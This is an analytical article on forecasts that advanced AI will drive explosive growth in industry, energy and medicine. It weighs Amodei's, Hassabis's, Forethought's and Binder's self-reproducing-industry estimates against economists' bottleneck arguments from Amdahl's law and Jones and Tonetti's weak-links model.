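# Forecasts that advanced AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine, and how to test them

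## What is forecast, by whom, and on what conditions

The heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some researchers who study the technology's future, forecast that advanced AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine. In the boldest forecasts, machines build more machines until industry doubles its output every year, and biology makes a century of progress in a decade or less. Most economists expect much smaller and slower effects. For comparison, output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) found no sign that the rate was rising.

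The forecasts differ widely. An industry that doubled every year for ten years would end up about a thousand times its starting size, while a much-quoted low estimate is that AI will add about 1% to US output over a decade. Part of this gap is real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people are forecasting different quantities, on different conditions.

### Growth rates, doubling times and productivity

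A quantity growing continuously at a rate g per year has a doubling time of ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g, years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, roughly the pace of the world economy, the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.03 = 23 years. This shortcut becomes inaccurate at high annual rates, so the figures below use the exact formula for growth of r per year, compounded annually, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

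| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times today's rate. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, uses a similar threshold. World output has never grown nearly that fast, but Davidson still judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

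Economists also separate growth that comes from using more inputs from growth that comes from using them better. The usual bookkeeping is:

growth of output = growth of A + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third. A is total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital. Since nobody can manufacture workers, long-run growth in output per person depends mostly on A.

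### Three claims that often run together

The mildest claim is that AI makes existing work somewhat better or cheaper, for example by helping a clerk draft letters faster or a plant waste less steel. In the equation, A rises once by the size of the saving, and growth then returns to its old pace. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, is closely associated with this view. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives Acemoglu's estimate, without naming him, as about 1% of US output over a decade, or a tenth of a percentage point a year. Binder objects that the estimate more or less assumes AI stays at its 2023 capabilities. Other economists are similarly reserved. OODA Loop's brief *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* points to an article that calls such growth in advanced economies "extremely unlikely over the next 10-15 years".

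A bolder claim is that AI speeds up research, which then yields new drugs, materials and machines. On this view, A grows faster each year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, once worked in biology and neuroscience. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that "powerful AI" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Read literally, that is between five times the present pace (50 years in 10) and twenty times (100 years in 5); he himself speaks of at least a tenfold rise in the rate of major discoveries. He expects the prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and cures for most mental illness. Cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible" to him, as does a human lifespan of 150 years. He also warns that he used no rigorous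 method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong. The essay mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy as further applications but focuses on other subjects.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, holds a similar view, though his exact position is less clear. On the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he said that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to "maybe months or maybe even weeks". CBS News paraphrased him as believing that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, but his own words were more tentative. VentureBeat quotes him from the broadcast as saying "one day maybe we can cure all disease", and in a post that week, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, he wrote "perhaps one day even solve all disease". The decade seems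 to come from his reply to a direct question, in which, according to ETV Bharat, he called the goal attainable "within the next decade or so". Fourteen months later, the blurb for another interview, Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, described him as believing that AI will help cure every disease within a decade. This version omits the "perhaps" and moves the deadline from about 2035 to about 2036. Hassabis also expects "radical abundance", an end to scarcity, but CBS News gives no quantity for it.

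Amodei has also given growth figures for the whole economy, and they vary. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* said that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. That same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he spoke of 5 to 10% growth alongside 10% unemployment, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* reports only as a possibility. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 10 to 20% was plausible and 300% was not. OODA Loop attributes 10 to 15% to him. He traces the 10 to 20% range to his 2024 essay, but the growth passage there is narrower, describing 20% a year in the developing world as "a dream scenario". At these rates the economy would double in anywhere from about 14 years to under four, and even the highest rate falls short of explosive growth.

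Some of his peers go further. OODA Loop quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay "Situational Awareness", on growth of "30%/year and beyond", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The brief takes Douglas to mean 100% a year, but his words would also fit growth of 15% a year, which is enough for two doublings in a decade.

The most far-reaching claim is that AI will replace human labour in factories as well as offices, so that industry can reproduce itself. Robots are capital, and an economy that can build its own workforce can grow very fast even if A does not grow. Researchers call the result an "industrial explosion". The research organisation Forethought published a first estimate, *The Industrial Explosion*, in May 2025. It suggests that the number of robots might double on the order of once a year, assuming today's physical technology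 and abundant AI labour to direct the machines. Its authors call it a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in August 2026 using US government data on what each industry buys from the others. He finds that once machines do all the labour, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two methods, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

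Binder's figure of doubling every year is for physical output. He declines to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP) because, he argues, the prices of machine-made goods would collapse, so it is not a forecast of 100% GDP growth. The figure also describes an economy that has already automated. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years (19% growth a year) and again in another two.

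Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Binder assumes no new science. AI could also design excellent drugs while people still built every factory by hand. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a good result from a drug laboratory would be weak evidence that robots can build robots.

### Powerful AI, AGI and the word "if"

Most of the bold forecasts depend on a kind of AI that their holders expect but do not claim to have. Amodei's "powerful AI" has these properties:

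- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering, and can for instance prove unsolved theorems.
- It can use every channel open to a person working remotely, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and internet, and through them it can order materials or direct experiments.
- It completes tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary.
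- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- It runs in millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may hold it back.
- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He dislikes the more common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. Binder's definition includes a test of cost that Amodei's does not. A system that was smarter than every Nobel laureate but extremely expensive to run might still find a cure for a cancer, but it would be too expensive to use for work such as mining. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI.

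When a forecast depends on such a condition, its due date depends on when the condition is met. Amodei's 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026, or take much longer; in January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably more. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, his compressed century of biology would be due between 2031 and 2036. If it arrived in 2040, the due date would move to between 2045 and 2050, and the delay would not make the forecast wrong. Binder writes that no one knows whether AGI will arrive "in 2030 or 2050". A forecast that disease will end by about 2035 has a fixed date, so it can be checked then.

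A reader has to multiply probabilities to turn a conditional forecast into a dated one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance to powerful AI by 2030 and, if it arrives by then, a 40% chance that the medical century follows within ten years. The chance of both is 20%, so a person can find the essay's reasoning fairly persuasive and still think the result unlikely by 2040.

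Some of the forecasts that economists and AI researchers quarrel over are therefore compatible. Acemoglu's 1% and Binder's yearly doubling could both be right if AI stays near its 2023 abilities for a decade and AGI comes later. Binder has a point when he complains that economists usually "deny the premise" that AGI will arrive. But anyone planning a power grid for 2035 mostly needs to know whether it will arrive by then, and his calculation doesn't address that.

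When the effects promised by a conditional forecast fail to appear, the forecaster can reply that the condition has not yet been met. The more vaguely the condition is defined, the harder it is to test that reply. Observers could check whether a system completes week-long tasks unaided, or how many copies of it run, but people could dispute for years whether it is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields".

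### From capability to use

Even with an AI system that met every item on Amodei's list, curing patients or lighting houses would depend on five steps: capability, invention, testing, construction and use. The system must be able to do the relevant work. Somebody must then use it to invent a drug, a battery material or a machine. Tests must show that the invention works and is safe. A drug must be tried in people, and a material must be made and measured. Companies must then build the plants that produce the invention, and doctors, firms and households must start using it.

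Speeding up one step does not speed up the others. If invention took three years out of ten and AI cut it to nothing, the patient would still wait seven. The forecasts concern different steps. Hassabis is talking about invention when he says that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient", as Fortune (2026) reports. At the time of that report, his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, had cancer drugs in preclinical work, the stage before tests in people, and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. Binder's yearly doubling is about construction and requires no inventions. Amodei's medical forecast covers almost the whole chain, and he adds that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

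The optimists allow for some delay in the last step, use. Amodei told Patel that AI would spread extremely fast "but not infinitely fast", and that a revolution in robotics might take another year or two. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable for a forecast with no date, but a promise for 2035 would fail if adoption were delayed by a few years.

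Because of the order of the steps, a surge of inventions would show up years before any change in death rates or industrial output. A lack of change in those figures is therefore, for now, weak evidence against the forecasts. A surge of inventions would be only partial evidence for them, because the later steps would still have to follow.

| Claim | Holder | Condition | Date | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
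| AI improves existing work | Acemoglu, as Binder reports him | AI stays near its 2023 abilities | Over a decade | About 1% of US GDP |
| AI speeds up biology | Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI arrives | 5–10 years after arrival | 50–100 years of progress |
| AI ends disease | Hassabis, April 2025, as CBS News paraphrases him | None stated | About 2035 | End of disease "within reach" |
| AI raises overall growth | Amodei, February 2026, to Patel | Much more capable AI | None given | 10–20% a year |
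| AI drives explosive growth | Davidson, June 2021 | AI substitutes very effectively for human labour | By 2100 | Over 30% a year, "plausible" |
| Robots build robots | Forethought, May 2025 | Abundant AI labour, today's physical technology | None given | Robot numbers double about yearly |
| Automated industry reproduces itself | Binder, August 2026 | AGI, and full automation of physical labour | None given | Physical output doubles about yearly |
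| Power supply expands during the build-out | Binder, August 2026 | AGI arrives | About 4 years after arrival | Electricity generation doubles |

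## The argument that automated industry could double its output every year

Forethought and Binder reach their yearly doubling by the same reasoning. An AI that can do all the cognitive work people do can also control machines, and factories can mass-produce those machines cheaply. A shortage of workers now limits how much output an economy can usefully reinvest in new capacity, and robots would remove that limit. Industry would then grow as fast as its capital (its factories, machines, power stations and roads) could make more capital. Most of the arithmetic concerns this last step, but the result also depends on the earlier ones.

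### From cognitive work to cheap robots

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering call for real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. He thinks robot hardware has been good enough for decades but has lacked a competent controller. Industrial arms have exceeded human arms in force and precision for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have also controlled manipulators remotely since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build under water and perform surgery.

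The manipulators show that a machine under skilled control can do skilled work. They are weaker evidence that machines can do all the work of a steel mill or a building site at a human pace, because people used them only for a few special jobs where nobody could be present. Binder adds that robot hands are better than the split-hook prostheses with which amputees have farmed and welded. That comparison shows how far intelligence can make up for a poor hand, but it doesn't show how fast the work would go. In the first part of his series of online posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that any remaining lack of dexterity will be "straightforwardly solvable" once advanced AI exists.

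The premise that AGI could operate robots is true by definition if AGI must be able to do any remote job and operating a robot from a distance counts as one. Doubt about dexterity then becomes doubt about when AGI will arrive. In Forethought's estimate, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, physical automation starts later than cognitive automation, partly because companies have far more records of office work than of manual work.

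Binder argues that robots will be cheap because their parts resemble those of a car. In his example, a robot costs $30,000 and a human worker costs $30 an hour. A robot that worked all 8,760 hours of the year would do work worth $30 × 8,760 = $262,800. It would earn back its price in 30,000 / 262,800 = 0.114 years, or about six weeks.

This example assumes that the robot never stops and does as much work per hour as a person. It leaves out the cost of electricity, repairs and the computing that controls the robot. It also assumes a lower price than full-size robots sell for today. Binder puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although one child-sized model sells for about $13,500. A $300,000 robot working half the hours would take well over two years to pay for itself. The example also values the robot's work at a human wage, which would fall once millions of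 robots could do the same job. Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the number of robots would not necessarily double every six weeks, because its owner could buy another only if somebody had the factory, steel and motors to build it.

Binder observes that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment replaces worn-out capital. Labour limits growth because building many more factories today would be pointless with nobody free to staff them.

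### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up before robots take over. In their first stage people still do the physical work, but AI directs it. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them in real time, improves the running of whole factories and coordinates large projects. The authors multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
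|---|---|
| Workers become more productive | about 2 times |
| Firms become better run | about 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 times |
| Combined | about 10 times |

The product is 12, which they round down. In their summary, Forethought puts the gain "within a few years".

The tenfold figure is probably too high. The authors cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, so a doubling would bring everyone up to the level of the best. The factors may also overlap, since good firms owe part of their lead to good workers. In the third part of his series, Binder uses much lower numbers for the gain from better management. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes AGI could close only about a third of the spread between plants. The threefold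 figure may rest on a different measure, but the gap between the estimates is large. A reader commenting on Forethought's note pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so it would be hard to double the number of manual workers. If better workers still doubled output, but better management gave a factor of 1.5 and extra workers 1.2, the combined gain would be 3.6. Another critic, David Manheim, argued for a higher figure because a few workers may be many times better than the average.

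In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the network's doubling time in two ways.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to divide the value of a factory's capital by the value it adds in a year. US manufacturing in 2022 produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. That may be too short, because factories take time to build and human labour makes up about half the cost of making capital goods. But automated plants could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. The authors estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

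The other method resembles Binder's payback example. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working three times the hours at twice the average productivity would produce $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to buy a $100,000 robot in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory. If firms normally spread that cost over ten years, they would have to recover it in one for the robot population to double in a year. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections bring the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human cognitive labour brings it back to about one.

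So many rough adjustments can justify an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The main text of the note gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years". According to the note, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. However, those industries drew steel, power and workers from an economy far larger than themselves, which an entire industrial system cannot do.

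Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to come faster as producers learn. In the industries for which they found data, costs usually halve after one to ten doublings of production, and they guess that robots would need one to five. A robot that costs half as much to build can multiply twice as fast. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, any number of doublings would fit within six years. Output cannot keep doubling without limit in that time, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration.

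Forethought's note uses biology to estimate the limit on doubling speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The third stage, nanotechnology, would use very small machines that multiply at similar speeds. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. There is little evidence for such speeds. The note extends learning curves from ordinary industries over a billionfold increase in the number of robots, and the comparison with biology is limited because animals don't have to build chip factories to reproduce. Some readers of the note thought its estimate too slow for a superintelligence. Another thought it too fast, because a solar-powered factory must wait until its panels have gathered enough energy to make their replacements.

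### How to calculate the growth of a self-reproducing economy

Binder's method replaces Davidson and Hadshar's single ratio with an account of what every industry needs from every other. The idea is easiest to see in an economy with one product, a machine that makes machines, and no workers. Suppose that each dollar's worth of machines makes $0.70 worth of new machines a year, and that 6% of the stock wears out. The stock grows at

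g = 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 per year

and doubles in 0.69 / 0.64 = 1.1 years. This g is a continuous rate, so the shortcut 0.69 / g is exact. Over a full year the stock grows by about 90%, because the new machines start work before the year is over.

In a real economy, making machines requires inputs from other industries, which need capital of their own. Suppose making a dollar's worth of machinery takes 50 cents' worth of electricity. If machine shops and power stations both need one dollar of capital per dollar of yearly output, each dollar of yearly machinery output requires $1.50 of capital in total. Ignoring wear, the economy can grow at 1 / 1.50, or 67% a year. If power stations need three dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, the total rises to $2.50 and growth falls to 40%. A supplier that needs a lot of capital therefore slows every industry that depends on it.

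Binder does this calculation for 398 sectors of the US economy. His main source is the government's input-output table for 2017, which records how many dollars' worth of each product every industry used up, such as the steel that carmakers used. Other official tables give the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. He adds roads, water systems and public power stations, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each of the 398 sectors the average for its broad industry.

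Everything the economy makes must go somewhere. Leaving out foreign trade, as Binder does, the balance is:

output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption

or, in symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x is a list of each sector's yearly output and c is what households consume. The table A gives the amount of each good used up per dollar of each product, D the amount needed to replace worn-out capital, and B the amount tied up as capital. To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and lets every sector grow at the same rate g. The equation becomes

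x − Ax − Dx = gBx

The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that, for such tables, only one rate g allows every sector to have a positive output. This is called the von Neumann growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%.

Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time. His main results assume that plants produce as much as they could if they ran around the clock as in wartime, with breaks for maintenance. He takes this measure, called "emergency utilisation", from a Census Bureau survey, and thinks robots could at least match it. The table below also gives results for plants running as they do now.

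| Costs and delays, added in turn | Growth rate, plants run as now | Doubling time | Growth rate, emergency utilisation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
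| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The US result is not unusual among rich countries. Using coarser data for 18 of them, Binder finds rates with free labour ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are faulty. The same method gives 0.54 for the US.

### Computing, energy, construction and saving

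Robots and computing slow growth only a little in the central case, because robot factories and data centres together make up about 2% of output. When Binder assumes they cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilisation falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 0.9 to 1.5 years. His August article describes the effect of a tenfold increase as insignificant, which seems inconsistent with a two-fifths fall in the growth rate.

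A tenfold increase is also small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing is needed. Binder relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central value, one server with its share of the data centre costs about $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. If the work took a hundred times as much computing, the same server would replace little more than one worker. Replying to a reader as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs 1,000 times higher could be "a strong drag". He expects such a drag to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

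In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that the most advanced semiconductors could be the main bottleneck, since their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder doubts it because chips are a small part of the capital required, but he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that his broad sectors might hide the problem. Sector averages are poorly suited to finding one scarce machine on which everything else depends.

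Most metals are plentiful enough for several doublings. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of what remains. Coal would last, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. He therefore models a fully electric economy at emergency utilisation, using projected costs for 2030. The growth rate is 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage (doubling in 1.5 years), and 0.50 with nuclear power (doubling in 1.4 years).

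These figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, although Binder says that step in the calculation already allows for replacing fossil fuels. They also exclude construction delays and consumption. If those reduced the solar figure by the same proportion as the main one, growth would be about 0.2 and output would take more than three years to double. Even that may be too fast. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage could not make solar power reliable, and said that batteries can be expensive.

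Binder assumes an average construction delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average delay means a construction time of about a year. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The assumption seems reasonable for factories. If the average delay for buildings were two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 before any allowance for mining or energy.

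The last row of the table makes the greatest difference, and it depends on choices people make. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a society weighs consumption today against more consumption later. Machines that copy themselves in a year offer an enormous return, so people in the model reinvest over half of net output (his growth rate of 0.32 is 54% of 0.59). If they reinvested only a fifth, growth would be roughly 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.12 and output would double in about six years. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an online essay, gives a similar figure for a historical record, the growth of South Korea's capital stock at about 13%.

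Binder expects competition to keep saving rates high. If two equal countries could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. But one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so many goods, since all production today ultimately serves human customers. Another replied that states could put unlimited output into an arms race. That is possible, but the forecast would then depend on politics as much as on engineering.

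### The transition from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how long the US would take to reach that mix if AGI could automate every job tomorrow. He uses a simpler table of 71 sectors and imagines a planner who decides each year which industries to expand, while households keep consuming as much as they do now.

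A simple model shows why the change could be quick. In the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector starts from almost nothing but grows exponentially. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly the share the US now invests in physical capital, the economy would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would still double in about twelve years.

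In the full model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the US makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that matter, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. His four-year estimate for its first doubling depends on how intensively plants run and how long construction takes. If plants run for today's hours and construction is not delayed, the first doubling takes 4.1 to 4.3 years. Emergency utilisation cuts this to 2.4 years, and adding delays of up to half a year brings it back to about four. The doubling would take longer with both today's hours and realistic delays.

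Saving affects the first doubling less than it affects long-run growth. When households consume 70% of output and construction delays average a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further benefit, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would shorten the doubling by a few months at most.

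The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and factories might even hire more people during the boom.

The four years begin when every industry can use mature automation, and Binder acknowledges that investors and builders would need time to learn. But he argues that companies will have automated a good deal before AGI arrives. His model doesn't show how fast real power companies can build, because it assumes a planner who never waits for a permit or misjudges demand.

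### Using data from factories run by people

Binder's tables describe the US in 2017, when people ran every plant. He considers this a cautious choice, because companies designed those plants around human bodies and wages. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates what would happen if companies redesigned production for cheap robots but used only existing or older technology. Offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments would disappear. Factories would buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They would also use more labour and less equipment.

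His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, which means output doubles every four to eight months. He is most confident in the savings from removing offices and other provisions for people, which on their own raise the growth rate to 0.88. He warns readers not to take the numbers for the shift towards labour too seriously, because economists measured this effect from small changes in wages and he applies their measurements to a fall of more than 90%.

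Construction delays also limit these gains. In a one-product economy where new capital takes τ years to enter service, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where a is the rate without delay and e is the base of natural logarithms. With a = 0.79 and a delay of half a year, g is 0.59. Doubling a to 1.58 raises g only to 0.97. As capital becomes more productive, waiting for it takes up more of the doubling time, and better machines help less.

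Part of the extra speed comes from using older production methods. Binder calculates that the Von Neumann rate of the US has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill needed more people but less capital per ton than a modern one, so it would better suit an economy with cheap robot labour. The postwar economy always grew far more slowly than its Von Neumann rate, which is consistent with his claim that labour limits growth. But this also means nobody has seen an economy grow near that rate, and problems that no table records might appear if one did.

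Using 2017 data may be a less cautious choice than Binder thinks. An input-output table lists what plants bought but not what their workers did when a delivery was late or a machine jammed, and the model assumes that robots will handle all of that work at a known cost. The model also assumes that doubling every input doubles output, however large industry becomes. That is reasonable for adding one factory beside another, but less certain for an economy with sixteen times its present share of machinery. Binder wrote the appendices, which contain the equations and data choices, with heavy help from an AI model and calls them less polished than the rest.

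Published criticism has mostly concerned the wider idea of explosive growth. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay that discusses Davidson's work, predicts an intelligence explosion and faster science, but growth that is lower by orders of magnitude. A commenter on Forethought's note complained that it ignored raw materials and the steps that cannot be sped up. Binder has since addressed raw materials in some detail. In response to the objection that machines cannot do some tasks, he argues that workers freed from other tasks could do them.

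Vasco Grilo (2026), who reposted an interview with Binder, wrote in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder has conceded something similar, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

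## The argument that bottlenecks will keep growth slow

Binder's yearly doubling assumes that machines can do every task industry needs. Most economists who expect slow growth doubt that this will happen soon, and they argue that partial automation would bring much smaller gains. They make three separate arguments, which people tend to group together as "bottlenecks". The first is that a process can go only as fast as its slow steps allow. The second is that making some tasks almost free achieves little if output also needs other tasks that stay scarce. The third is that firms may take decades to reorganise around a technology that already works.

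### The limit on speeding up a single process

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967, for computers with many processors. If AI makes a share f of a process s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, and AI can speed up nine years of the work but not the other year. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years, which is about 5.3 times faster overall. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the whole project is about 9.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster, because the other year of work would still take a year.

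The usual reply is that Amdahl's law limits how quickly one job finishes, not how many jobs can run at once. If AI made nine-tenths of the work nearly free, a company could run a hundred projects at the same time. That would help a buyer who wants more steel more than a patient waiting for a particular drug, so the law matters most in medicine, where clinical trials are the slow step. It still applies to industry, because a factory cannot help build the next one until it is finished. This is why construction delays slow growth in Binder's model.

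The share f can also change. When one step holds up everything else, people have a strong incentive to shorten or avoid it. Amdahl's law cannot predict whether they will succeed, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence about that step.

### Tasks that need one another

A more general version of the objection concerns whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a standard formula for output that depends on many tasks:

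Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.3 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 3%. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and the two Stanford economists call the scarce tasks "weak links".

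With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). One unit of each task gives half a unit of output. An infinite amount of the first task, with the second still at one unit, only doubles output to one unit.

Bottlenecks also explain what economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. As machine-made goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things that machines cannot make cheaply. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, yet its players' pay has to keep up with wages in industries that have become far more productive. Economic growth then depends more and more on activities that improve slowly.

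Computing gives some evidence for weak links. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The share fell because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if σ is below one.

If machines did tasks that make up a share s of all costs in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

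(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1 / (1 − s), the same as Amdahl's limit. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% richer at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Cognitive work is perhaps a third of the economy. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to more than three times its present level at 0.75.

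### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

These are one-off gains. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research, so that automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth did not speed up over that period, but they calculate that without the increase in automation, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would have been lost.

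In the cautious simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model breaks down.

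Weak links do not necessarily mean slow growth. On the fast path, growth by 2040 is already close to Amodei's 10 to 20% a year. In his May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) sums up his view by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

The estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft projected income 19% above trend by 2060, but the March version projects 13%. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and warned in the January draft that this was the weakest part of their work. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point lead of machines over people could be as small as 0.1 points.

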